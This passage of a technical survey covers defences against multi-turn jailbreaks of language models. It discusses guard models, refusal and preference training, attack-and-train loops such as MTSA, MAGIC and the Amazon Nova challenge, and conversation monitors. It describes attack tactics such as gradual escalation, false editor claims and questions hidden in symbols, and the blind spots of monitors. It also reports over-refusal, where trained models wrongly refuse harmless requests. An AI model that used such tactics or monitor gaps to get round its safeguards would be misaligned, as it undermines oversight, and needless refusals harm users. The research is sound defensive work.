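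A reasonable compromise is to replay the tester's messages one at a time and check after each reply whether the next message still makes sense. The attacker model takes over at the first message that doesn't. This keeps the human-written messages for as long as they fit the new assistant's replies, and the whole conversation is on-policy. It requires an extra check per turn, and the check can be wrong.

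A developer can also train an attacker model on the recordings and run it live, which Scale AI suggests as a use for MHJ. The attacker would learn human wording and tactics without being tied to any saved conversation. However, MHJ lacks the target model's replies, so the attacker could learn that people sometimes apologize and try another approach, but the data wouldn't show whether a refusal came first. Anthropic's collection includes replies, so it is more useful for teaching how people react to them, although its attacks are older and cruder.

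### A guard model trained without replies

If the replies are missing or out of date, a developer might do without them. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained guard models (ready-made classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) on the user's messages alone. The method joins these messages into one text, formatted as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or Python code. In the novel example, the guard's input would be the four questions, one under another, without the assistant's answers.

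The training set has 779 conversations, 385 unsafe and 394 safe. The unsafe ones come from Anthropic's transcripts and a set of automated multi-turn attacks, and the safe ones come from Anthropic's ordinary training conversations. Kim kept only conversations with at least eight user messages, and the average is 10.6. Most of Anthropic's recorded attacks ended within four turns, so the ones in this set are unusually persistent.

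Kim tested three guard models on SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn attacks, and trained each version three times. These are the average shares of attacks that the guards caught:

| Guard model | Full conversations | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

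The main result is that Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of attacks with hyphens, up from 54.9% with full conversations. Replacing the hyphens with numbers, which leaves the words unchanged, cut the rate to 33.6%. A guard that had learned to recognize attacks from their content shouldn't depend so heavily on punctuation. The training on full conversations may also have had no effect, since Qwen3Guard caught exactly 54.9% in all three runs even though they used different random seeds.

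For the other two guards, removing the replies made detection worse with every layout. Kim reports no statistically significant difference between the best compressed guard and Nemotron given full conversations. That is weak evidence that they are equally good, because there were only three runs of each. The compressed guard missed 6.2% of attacks, compared with 1.0% for Nemotron.

Kim gives no false positive rate for SafeDialBench, so a guard could score well by calling nearly everything unsafe. The only false positive rates come from a small test with 102 attacks from MHJ and 93 harmless conversations. In that test, LlamaGuard with the hyphen layout caught 98.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation (1.1%). The same guard and layout caught only 24.1% of the attacks in SafeDialBench, a weakness that a developer who tested only on MHJ would have missed.

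The compressed training set comes to 169,153 tokens, while the conventional approach uses 15.7 million, or 93 times as many. About 7.3 million of the conventional tokens go to generating the assistant's replies with a language model, which isn't necessary when a recording still has them. The remaining 8.5 million is high partly because the conventional guard trains on each conversation cut off after every turn, so that it learns to judge unfinished ones. A ten-turn conversation becomes ten examples with 55 turns in total. The compressed guard trains once on the finished conversation, so some of the saving comes from dropping the unfinished examples and has nothing to do with replies.

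Even 15.7 million tokens is a small training run, and each of Kim's runs took about half an hour. Compression matters more in deployment, because a busy service checks conversations all day. Qwen3Guard processed an average of 173 tokens per compressed conversation, compared with 3,231 per full conversation.

Two conversations can contain exactly the same user messages, with the assistant declining to discuss the last chapter in one and naming the sister in the other. Compression removes this difference, so the guard has to give both conversations the same label, however well it is trained. Kim acknowledges that the method can miss a model that has begun to comply. Attacks that build on the model's replies are the worst case for this design. In tests by Sheta and colleagues, a different detector that reads only user messages did little better than chance on successful Crescendo attacks.

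After the replies are removed, the user's outright request for the ending, question buried in symbols and false claim to be an editor all remain. The tester's last message also preserves some of the assistant's side by mentioning "what you said about her". The four messages may be enough if the label concerns only whether the user seems to want the ending. They also contain none of the style of last year's assistant, which the guard might otherwise learn by mistake, though the tester's questions still reflect what that assistant said.

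## Turning attack conversations into training examples

A saved attack shows what the target model did wrong, but to train the model, a developer also needs to supply what it should have done. In the conversation about the novel, the assistant's first reply answers a question about themes and has nothing wrong with it. The second hints that the sister has more to hide than she lets on, and the third names her as the culprit. The third reply is the obvious one to change because it breaks the rule. Changing the second would stop the attack sooner, but apart from the hint, it was a good answer to a fair question.

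The developer must also choose the new reply. A flat refusal is easy to write and check. Declining the question and offering another topic takes more work, but is far more useful to a user who wasn't attempting an attack.

### Replacing the harmful reply with a refusal

The simplest method, which Ren and colleagues used for SafeMTData, is to replace the first harmful reply with a refusal and fine-tune the model on the result.

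A model trained only on refusals would soon refuse harmless requests too, so developers add ordinary instructions and answers, commonly two for every safety example. For SafeMTData's 1,680 conversations, that means 3,360 ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues both used this ratio to train models on SafeMTData, with ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of everyday chats. Rahman and colleagues also report a ratio of one to two, but their wording could mean two safety examples for every ordinary one. All three teams took the ratio from earlier work, so it is more a convention than a tested optimum.

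The ratio also counts conversations, while the training loss is summed over tokens. With one refusal for every two ordinary answers, if a refusal has 40 tokens and an ordinary answer has 400, refusals are a third of the examples but less than 5% of the text the model learns to write. Two developers who use the same one-to-two ratio may therefore put very different weight on refusing if their responses differ in length.

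### What the model learns from the refusals

Suppose the publisher makes 500 of these examples. They all involve the sister and end in a refusal after a few friendly turns, while the ordinary chats are about recipes and spreadsheets. The model can fit this data by refusing late in long conversations, or whenever the sister comes up, without learning to protect the ending.

There is good evidence that models learn to refuse the topic. The jump in false refusals that Lu and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B also appeared on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. After refusal training, Qwen2.5-14B refused 62.7% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in PHTest, up from 4.0%. PHTest consists of single prompts, so the model can't have been reacting to the length of the conversation. ActorAttack still succeeded 52.0% of the time after the training, down from 71.5%.

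The evidence that models learn to refuse only at the end is weaker. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on SafeMTData, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 47.2% to 3.1%, but the model's compliance with the plain, single-message harmful requests in WildGuardTest rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. A model that had learned to refuse mainly after a long buildup would behave this way. However, when Lu and colleagues trained a model of the same family on the same dataset, its compliance with HarmBench's direct requests fell from 26.3% to 5.4%.

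Refusing only at the end is a weakness even when it works, because the user can take the hint about the sister into a new conversation with no suspicious history.

Refusal training may also damage unrelated abilities, though measurements of the damage differ. Rahman and colleagues found that adding SafeMTData cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on school math problems from 70% to 33%. The other two teams found drops of only four to six points when they tested Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the larger drop probably came from how Rahman's team trained or tested its model.

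### Preference pairs

A refusal example contains only the reply the model should give, while a preference pair has the same history followed by a better reply and a worse one. In the novel example, the better reply declines to discuss the last chapter and the worse one names the sister. Both follow the same three questions, so the model can't tell from the topic alone which reply is better.

The usual training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Write h for the history, y⁺ for the better reply, y⁻ for the worse one, P for the model in training and P₀ for a frozen copy of it from before training. For each pair, training minimizes

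−log σ( β [ log P(y⁺ | h)/P₀(y⁺ | h) − log P(y⁻ | h)/P₀(y⁻ | h) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities counts. At the start, the two models are identical, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the polite refusal twice as probable and the leak half as probable, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22. Only the difference between the two terms matters. The loss also falls if both replies become less probable, as long as the leak does so faster, so DPO doesn't guarantee that the model will actually write the better reply.

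Lu and colleagues compared preference pairs with refusal training on conversations from SafeMTData. Llama-3-8B refused 41.0% of PHTest's harmless prompts with preference pairs and 57.3% with refusal training, while ActorAttack succeeded about equally often in both cases. On Qwen2.5-7B, preference pairs led to fewer false refusals than refusal training (32.3% versus 53.7%), but ActorAttack succeeded more often (38.0% versus 21.0%).

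The source of the worse replies may be part of the reason. SafeMTData no longer contains the harmful replies, so Lu and colleagues sent the dataset's user messages to another model, deepseek-chat, and kept the replies that a classifier labeled harmful. If the novel assistant would never have phrased the leak the way deepseek-chat did, making that phrasing less probable may do little to prevent the assistant's own leaks.

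### Changing the turns that prepare the harm

MUSE-D, the training half of Yan and colleagues' MUSE, extends preference pairs to the risky earlier turns that a tree search finds. A model reflects on each original reply and then writes a safer version. The clearest evidence of a benefit is from Qwen2.5-7B, where ActorAttack's success rate was 57.0% before training, 38.5% after ordinary preference training and 14.5% after MUSE-D. The gain was smaller against the tree search itself, where the corresponding rates were 78.5%, 54.5% and 47.5%. Yan and colleagues tested math, knowledge and chat quality afterward, but not false refusals.

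He and colleagues object that MUSE-D often rewrites a risky early reply as something close to a refusal, even when the reply was harmless in itself. The novel assistant might learn not to say which characters matter, which would make it useless to a reading group. Their own method treats the turns that prepare the harm differently from the turn that delivers it:

1. Find the exchanges that a successful attack needs by removing them one at a time. In the novel conversation, removing the question about themes changes nothing, while removing the hint about the sister leaves the assistant with nothing to resolve.
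2. Use a guard model to check the reply in each necessary exchange. If it is harmless and not a refusal, the turn is preparatory. If it is already harmful, the turn counts as delivering the harm, as does the last turn of every attack.
3. Rewrite the preparatory replies so that they still answer the question but within narrower limits. The assistant would name the narrator and the sister and discuss how they appear in the early chapters, without the hint.
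4. Rewrite the delivering replies as refusals that briefly explain the problem and, where possible, offer an alternative.
5. Train with DPO, using each rewrite as the better reply and the original as the worse one.

The first step will count some unneeded turns as necessary, but this does fairly little harm, since the model still learns to give a helpful answer in those turns. A bigger problem is that the model writing the narrower replies is told the attacker's goal. The novel assistant would have to learn to leave out the hint without knowing whether the user wants the ending, and it may add warnings to answers that need none.

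Starting from 5,000 harmful requests, He and colleagues obtained 4,464 successful attacks, which yielded 2,248 preparatory turns and 4,777 delivering ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the preparatory turns, and compared the results with the two older datasets:

| Training data | ActorAttack | MUSE's search | He and colleagues' attacker | Average | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
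| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 62.2% | 34.2% |
| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 13.6% | 32.6% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| Delivering turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 32.0% |
| Delivering and preparatory turns | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% | 35.6% |

(The paper gives 58.6% as the average for the untrained model, but its three rates average 62.2%.)

Each dataset in this table came from one of the three attacks, which gives it an advantage against that attack. When each dataset's own attack is excluded, the average attack success rate is 18.9% with SafeMTData, 40.9% with MUSE-D and 8.8% with the full version of the new method. The new method still has a clear lead, although it also had about four times as many examples as SafeMTData has conversations.

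The preparatory turns, the method's new idea, made very little difference to how many attacks succeeded. In a test on 159 harmful goals, adding them stopped three more attacks by ActorAttack and one more by He and colleagues' attacker, but let through one more by MUSE's search. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. He and colleagues also cite the method's better score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a sign that it avoids needless refusals. The gap is about 16 questions out of 448, and no test in the comparison measures needless refusals directly.

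Treating the hint and the leak differently still seems right to me, because training a model only on the turns where it leaks doesn't teach it to stop dropping hints. But showing the benefit would require a test that measures what the model gives away before the last turn, which attack success rates don't.

### Separating harmful from harmless inside the model

Another approach is to train the model's internal activations instead of its wording. Circuit breakers, for example, disrupt the activations that go with harmful text. When Lu and colleagues added multi-turn attack data to the training of circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 36.5% to 16.5%, but false refusals on PHTest doubled from 26.0% to 52.0%. They traced the problem to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, whose activations lie among the harmful ones, so disrupting the harmful activations also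 disrupts theirs.

Their method, X-Boundary, adds a term that pushes the two apart. Write a(x) for the activations that a text x produces in the model during training, and a₀(x) for those in the original model. The cosine of two sets of activations is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three averages:

Erase: max(0, cos(a(harmful), a₀(harmful)))

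Separate: max(0, cos(a(refusal), a₀(look-alike)))

Keep: ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖

The erase term turns the activations for harmful exchanges, such as the one that names the culprit, away from their old direction. The keep term holds the activations for ordinary chats, benign look-alikes and refusals where they were. Together, they tend to move harmful exchanges toward the activations of a refusal. The separate term therefore pushes refusals away from look-alikes, so that a friendly discussion of the sister doesn't end up in the region where the model refuses. The erase and separate terms have most of the weight early in training, and the keep term's weight increases later.

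The harmful multi-turn replies again came from deepseek-chat. That may matter less here than for preference pairs, because the erase term depends on how the defended model represents a harmful text, and the model can represent a text it didn't write. But training on these replies could still miss leaks in the defended model's own style.

These are the results on Llama-3-8B. XSTest is a smaller set of harmless prompts that people wrote by hand:

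| Training | ActorAttack | Crescendo | False refusals, PHTest | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34.0% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Refusals | 19.5% | 8.0% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
| Preference pairs | 17.5% | 14.0% | 41.0% | 20.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 52.0% | 23.6% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 28.7% | 8.4% |

X-Boundary did as well as circuit breakers against both attacks, with far fewer false refusals, though it still doubled the false refusal rate on PHTest. Its advantage was larger on Qwen2.5-14B, where it falsely refused 8.3% of PHTest prompts, compared with 64.3% for circuit breakers, and ActorAttack had nearly equal success rates against the two defenses.

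Some of the improvement comes from adding look-alikes alone. Lu and colleagues took up to 500 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects from a public collection and had GPT-4o answer them. On Llama-3-8B, adding these examples cut false refusals on XSTest from 23.6% to 14.0%, and the separate term cut them further to 8.4%.

However, adding look-alikes without the separate term can weaken the defense. On Mistral-7B, it raised the success rate of RedQueen, the attack that uses prewritten dialogue templates, from 11.5% to 30.0%. With the separate term, the rate was 13.5%. The best number of look-alikes also varied, from 500 for Llama-3-8B to 50 for Qwen2.5-14B, so a developer would have to tune it for each model.

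These false refusal tests and the look-alikes all use single prompts. They leave out the users a defense against multi-turn attacks is most likely to wrongly refuse, such as a reader who discusses a novel's themes and characters for three turns and then asks for similar novels.

### Reasoning about the conversation before answering

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to assess the whole conversation in writing before each reply. (This method is unrelated to the one of the same name by He and colleagues.) The model first lists any signs of manipulation from a fixed set of 11, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, scores each from 1 to 10, and rates the overall risk from 1 to 5. It answers fully at a risk of 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

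When the user asks about the last chapter of the novel, the assessment might include a note about gradual escalation. The user may have finished the book and want to talk about it, or may be collecting the ending piece by piece. The rule forbids revealing the ending in either case, so the assistant declines. When the user asks which characters carry the theme, an innocent motive is much more likely, and the assistant answers.

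The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations and 2,400 ordinary ones. The attack conversations covered five kinds of attack on three target models. Each conversation became one example per turn, containing everything up to that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments. Where an assessment called for a refusal, the refusal replaced the original reply, and the other replies stayed as they were.

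This works well to stop the model from learning to refuse the topic. A five-turn attack might give four examples of answering questions about the sister and one of declining, so the model can't fit the data by refusing every question about her. But this method also leaves replies marked for caution unchanged, so the hint about the sister would stay in the training data as an answer to imitate. He and colleagues would rewrite it.

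After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight assessments and replies for each history, and received rewards for rating the risk correctly, finding the right signs of manipulation and giving a reply that fitted the correct action. The penalty for rating the risk one point too low was twice the penalty for rating it one point too high. At this stage, the researchers also added examples from 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, which they had not used in supervised fine-tuning.

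Across seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 29.0% after the first stage and to 14.5% after the second. The model fully answered 93.0% of harmless prompts before training, 90.1% after the first stage and 93.3% after the second. STAIR, an earlier defense that reasons about safety before answering, allowed 31.4% of attacks to succeed and fully answered only 53.1% of harmless prompts. The second stage changed both the training method and the data, so the improvement can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

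The training data included nothing from two of the seven attacks, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA. The defense still reduced Foot-in-the-Door's success rate from 80.8% to 20.0% and AMA's from 48.3% to 19.2%. It therefore generalized beyond the five attacks in its training data, though it did somewhat worse against these two than on average.

The false refusal tests were again PHTest and XSTest, which use single prompts. For longer conversations, the researchers report that the model detected signs of manipulation in almost none of the turns in harmless chats, compared with 85% of attack turns by the seventh turn. They don't say whether the harmless chats resembled attacks, which would make the test hard.

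The assessments average 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks, so the defense makes every user wait longer. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the 11 signs could write messages that avoid them, or try to manipulate the assessment itself.

Reinforcement learning makes the training data partly on-policy, because the defended model writes the reply that receives the reward. The earlier replies in each attack still come from saved conversations with the original Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B or GPT-OSS-120B.

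## Repeating attack and training as the target changes

To refresh the whole conversation rather than only the last reply, a developer has to attack the newly trained model, train on the results, and attack again.

### The attack-and-train loop

Call the target in round k Mₖ, the attacker Aₖ and the collection of training examples Dₖ. A round goes like this:

1. Run Aₖ against Mₖ on a set of goals and save every rollout.
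2. Judge the replies, pick the turns to change and write better replies for them. Collect harmless conversations with Mₖ as well.
3. Add the new examples to the old ones, so that Dₖ = Dₖ₋₁ ∪ (new examples).
4. Train on Dₖ to get Mₖ₊₁.
5. Test Mₖ₊₁ on attacks from earlier rounds, on attackers that took no part in the training, and on benign look-alikes.
6. Update the attacker to get Aₖ₊₁, and start again.

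Each round adds new attack messages, replies and labels. The goals can stay the same, and the examples from earlier rounds should stay in the dataset, as they do in DAgger. Suppose the attacker gets the novel's ending in round one by posing as a reading-group host, and in round two by posing as an editor. If the second round trains only on the editor conversations, the assistant may go back to revealing the ending to reading-group hosts. The old examples may no longer be typical of the assistant's conversations, but their correct replies haven't changed.

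The attacker needs updating because its old tactics may not suit the new target. He and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on the more resistant gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker that has learned to recover from early refusals may therefore need a more cautious opening after the target's next round of training.

### Scoring a reply by where it leads

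*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran three rounds of multi-turn attacks and training. The attacker was Zephyr-7B-beta, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning about the conversation before each message. The targets were Zephyr-7B-beta itself and Llama-2-7B-chat. Each round used 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and attacks were limited to five turns. The attacker and the target both trained on the resulting conversations.

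The target's training deals with the hint about the sister without anyone having to decide whether the hint is harmful. When the user asks which characters carry the theme, the software collects two possible replies, one with the hint and one without. It continues the conversation from each reply to the end, then scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness. Write h for the history, r and r′ for the two replies, R and R′ for the scores of the endings, P for the target at the start of the round and P′ for the target in training. Training minimizes

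( (1/η) [ log P′(r | h)/P(r | h) − log P′(r′ | h)/P(r′ | h) ] − (R − R′) )²

where η sets how strongly a difference in scores changes the probabilities. If the conversation without the hint ends in a polite refusal and scores 0.9, and the one with the hint ends in a leak and scores 0.2, the difference is 0.7. With η at 1, the loss reaches zero when the reply without the hint has become about twice as probable, relative to the other, as it was before (e^0.7 ≈ 2).

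Scoring a reply from a single continuation is unreliable because the continuation can end well or badly by chance. Guo and colleagues build their pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations, so the pairs are more likely to include lucky and unlucky endings. Averaging several continuations of each reply would be more reliable but would take more compute.

These are the attack success rates after each round. The first attacker is the one from MTSA's final round. ActorAttack and RedQueen took no part in the training:

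| Round | MTSA's attacker on Zephyr | ActorAttack on Zephyr | RedQueen on Zephyr | MTSA's attacker on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.5% | 43.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 42.5% | 24.5% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 17.0% | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 23.5% | 12.5% | 19.5% | 24.0% |

The defense improved in every round, including against the two outside attacks. The attacker improved too, but much less. Its success rate against the original Zephyr was 67.0% after one round, 71.0% after two and 74.5% after three.

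The final 23.5% is probably too optimistic. In each round, the attacker and the target learn from the same conversations, so the last attacker had trained only against the target as it stood at the start of round three, not against the finished model. The 200 test requests come from AdvBench, which also supplied 317 of the training goals, so some may overlap.

Guo and colleagues compared their method, MTSA, with MART and HARM, whose success rates on Zephyr after three rounds were 48.5% and 52.5%. All three methods work in rounds, so MTSA's lead can't show whether repeating the attack is worthwhile. It does suggest that how each round trains the target matters, although the test used MTSA's own attacker.

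### Attacker and target as players in a game

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and the target as opponents with separate weights. In the basic game, the attacker rewrites a request once and the target answers once. The target learns for 15 training steps while the attacker stays frozen, then they swap. The researchers planned 300 steps but stopped at 200, which makes about 13 of these 15-step blocks if the count covers both models.

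The targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless, and the attacker rewrites both kinds, so it also produces harmless requests that resemble attacks. A guard model scores each reply. The target gets 1 point for a safe reply and loses 1 for a harmful one. It gets another half point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses half a point for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the target's with the sign reversed, plus half a point if the attacker follows the required format or minus half a point if it doesn't.

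Wen and colleagues prove that if a safe refusal is always available, every reply is safe at a certain equilibrium of this game. At this equilibrium, the target gives the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. The proof assumes most of what a developer is trying to achieve, and it does not show that training reaches the equilibrium.

In practice, training helped much less against multi-turn attacks than against single messages. On the disguised harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, which are all single messages, it cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. In the multi-turn test, X-Teaming's attacker had ten prepared plans for each of 158 requests and up to three turns per plan. At least one plan worked for 94.9% of requests before training and 85.4% afterward. The share of all plans that worked fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. The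 researchers had adapted the game to conversations by instructing the attacker to take earlier replies into account, but they gave it no multi-turn examples to learn from first.

The paper has a heatmap of results from pitting attackers and targets from different stages of training against one another. The attacker improves faster at first, then the target catches up and the results level off. The paper doesn't tabulate success rates by round.

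### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

In 2025 Amazon ran a version of this loop with human teams. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how five university teams built attack bots and five others defended an 8-billion-parameter coding model that Amazon had made for the challenge. An attack succeeded if the model wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack.

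In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000. Each conversation had up to five prompts. A code scanner looked for security flaws, and where it found none, three cybersecurity experts read the conversation and voted. The teams received annotated data to use before the next tournament. From the second tournament on, attackers also got 200 unscored conversations per defender to look for weaknesses. Teams couldn't adjust their bots by hand between this phase and the scored round, but the bots could adapt by themselves.

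Virginia Tech's team, Hokie Tokie, came second in the first tournament and first in the second. *Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned failures into new training data. They collected conversations in which their model had written unsafe code, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair the code, and rescanned it, repeating the repair and scan until the scanner found nothing. They also ran Crescendo-style attacks on their second-tournament model, with GPT-4o as the attacker. The attacks obtained code with security flaws in 825 of 3,000 attempts.

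To produce some of the new data, the team extracted 983 attack "skills" from failed conversations, such as gradually escalating a request, then had Claude write new conversations that combined them. Because Claude wrote both sides, these conversations included the attackers' tactics but not the defended model's own replies.

The team kept all its earlier data and went back to Amazon's original model each time it trained on the enlarged collection. These are its results for the versions associated with the three tournaments. (The paper's text credits some of the second version's results to the first, so the figures here follow its table.)

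| Test | Original model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests, single-turn: wrote code | 77.0% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Malicious requests, multi-turn: wrote code | 91.5% | 45.7% | 62.7% | 34.0% |
| Same conversations, failures according to a language model | 72.0% | 39.0% | 35.6% | 21.0% |
| Multi-turn conversations from past failures: code with flaws | 42.2% | 46.6% | 57.8% | 22.2% |
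| Harmless request after malicious ones: answered | 98.3% | 71.1% | 59.3% | 96.6% |

Version 2 was better than version 1 on single messages but apparently worse in conversations. It also refused more harmless requests. Version 3 did better in conversations and refused fewer harmless requests after the team added multi-turn attacks and more examples of harmless requests.

The setback may be smaller than it looks. In the second row, any Python code counts as a failure, even if harmless, and the language model's judgments of the same conversations showed a slight improvement. The past failures came from tournaments and practice rounds, so some of these conversations are in the test because version 2 failed on them. Version 3 trained on repaired failures from the same sources, which gave it an advantage.

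Version 3 also combines separately trained copies of the model. One, trained with extra refusal examples, reads each request first and can block it. Another, trained with extra examples of secure code, writes the answer. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the new data alone. It also came with a loss of coding ability, as the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 94.0% for version 1 to 73.8% for version 3.

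Attackers also changed their methods. In the second tournament, they relied heavily on direct malicious requests and gradual escalation. By the later practice rounds, they used more role-play and false claims about security. No team kept the lead permanently. CTU's *Team AlquistCoder Advances to the Finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) reports that the Czech team won the round before the finals. The challenge is good evidence that the loop is workable with many independent attackers, but it had no comparison group that trained on a fixed dataset.

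### How joint training fails

An attacker may find one tactic that works and stop trying others. Amazon discouraged this by scaling down an attacker's score if its successful attacks were too similar. Guo and colleagues rewarded their attacker for variety. For its initial fine-tuning, they compared using all 400 of their example attacks with using only the 200, 100 or 50 least similar ones, and ran one round with each set. The 100 least similar gave the best combination of harmfulness and variety. Even so, they say their attacks are limited to what their handmade starting templates cover.

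A trained attacker can also become ineffective against the target it trained with. MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 58.0% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against the target it had trained with, it succeeded on only 9.0%, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%. That target was still vulnerable to other attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, an outside attack that builds its own library of strategies, succeeded against it on 54.7% of a different set of requests. The only safe way to decide when to stop training is to test the target with attackers it did not face in training.

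The target, meanwhile, may learn to refuse everything, and MAGIC's scoring can encourage this. A target that always refuses gets 1.5 points for each harmful request and 0.5 for each harmless one, an average of 1. A target that answers every harmless request and complies with a share p of harmful ones averages 1.5 − 1.5p. Refusing everything therefore scores higher if the attacker succeeds more than a third of the time.

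Wen and colleagues tested what happens when they remove parts of the game. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, all on single messages:

| Training | Disguised harmful requests: attack success | Harmless requests that look like attacks: answered | XSTest: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker, plain harmful requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
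| Learning attacker without initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full game blocked fewer attacks than any of the reduced versions, but it answered more harmless requests than the versions with a frozen or initially untrained attacker. A likely reason is that its look-alikes kept changing along with its attacks, so the target couldn't rely on a fixed set of suspicious features. A false refusal test can be misleading, since the version without an attacker answered nearly everything in XSTest but refused about half of the harmless requests that resembled attacks.

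Hokie Tokie addressed this by making minimal edits to malicious requests until they became harmless, then training on both versions. Guo and colleagues included harmless prompts in every round and rewarded helpfulness. Their paper reports the result inconsistently. A table shows Zephyr's false refusals on XSTest falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, while the text mentions an increase of 5.62%.

Forgetting is harder to assess because few of these tests measure it directly. MTSA's penalty for moving too far from the previous round's model should help, and neither outside attack became more successful over three rounds. Hokie Tokie kept its old examples, yet version 2 did worse than version 1 on some conversations. Keeping old data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model retains what it learned from it, perhaps because each old example has less weight as the collection grows. A more direct test would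 run every earlier attacker against the newest target, as MAGIC does for its heatmap.

Finally, if training works, each round needs more attempts than the last to produce the same number of successful attacks. At MTSA's success rates on Zephyr, 100 successful attacks take about 134 attempts before training and 426 after three rounds. Scoring can also add computation. Guo and colleagues' method, which continues conversations to score them, used 2,158 tokens in total, compared with 1,792 for training on only the last turn. That is 20% more (the paper says 17%), although fewer of those tokens went into training, which takes more computation. Human annotation can cost more than computation. Sahai and colleagues say its time and expense helped limit the number of conversations in the Amazon challenge.

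### Fresh rounds or a larger fixed dataset

None of these studies shows that fresh rounds of attack and training beat a larger fixed dataset when both use the same compute. A fair test would compare a model trained on, say, 3,000 rollouts against the original target with one trained on 1,000 rollouts against each of three successive versions. Both would use the same goals, training method and total compute, including the compute used to update the attacker. The researchers would then train a new attacker against each finished model and compare attack success rates and false refusals.

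MTSA's later rounds add more training as well as fresher conversations, so their gains could come from either. Hokie Tokie also changed its system's design. MAGIC's comparison with a frozen attacker is the closest to a controlled one, but the target's replies were fresh in both cases, so it isolates only the effect of letting the attacker learn. This reduced false refusals rather than successful attacks. Ren and colleagues gained little from enlarging SafeMTData, which is evidence against using a larger fixed dataset, but they didn't test whether fresh conversations would have done better.

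The evidence shows only that both help. Fresh rounds probably have an advantage for multi-turn attacks, because attacks on a trained target produce conversations that the old data don't contain, but nobody has measured how large that advantage is. MTSA's first round accounted for 63% of the total reduction on Zephyr and 70% on Llama-2. A developer with a small budget should therefore put most of it into a varied first round and save enough for a second, with an attacker retrained against the new model.

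## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A developer who doesn't want to keep retraining the target can train a monitor instead. A monitor needs different training data depending on how much of the conversation it reads and when it acts.

### What a monitor can see

| What the monitor reads | When it can act | Training data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| User messages only | Before the target replies | User messages, labeled by what the user seems to want |
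| User messages and earlier replies | Before the target replies | Conversations with their replies, up to the latest user message |
| All of that and the reply about to be sent | After the target writes the reply, before the user sees it | Conversations with labels that depend on each reply |

A monitor that reads only user messages can learn from recordings without replies, but like the compressed guards in *Defensive M2S*, it can't distinguish conversations that differ only in the replies. Suppose 100 readers send the novel assistant the same three messages, and the assistant names the sister in 30 of the conversations. The monitor can stop all 100 or none. If it stops them all, it also withholds 70 replies that didn't name her. A reader loses little if the assistant was going to refuse anyway, but some of the 70 would have been good answers about the early chapters.

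A monitor that also reads the earlier replies can detect that the assistant has hinted at the sister's secret. But it still has to predict whether the next reply will give away the ending, and a prediction learned from one target may be wrong for another. If the monitor can also read the next reply, it only has to recognize a leak.

If a monitor checks the finished reply, the service can't show the user that reply while the target is still writing it, and it pays to generate replies that nobody will see. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a system that makes three checks before the target runs and one on the finished reply.

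### The closure turn

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that reads each reply before the user does. At turn t, its input is

xₜ = (Hₜ₋₁, qₜ, r̃ₜ)

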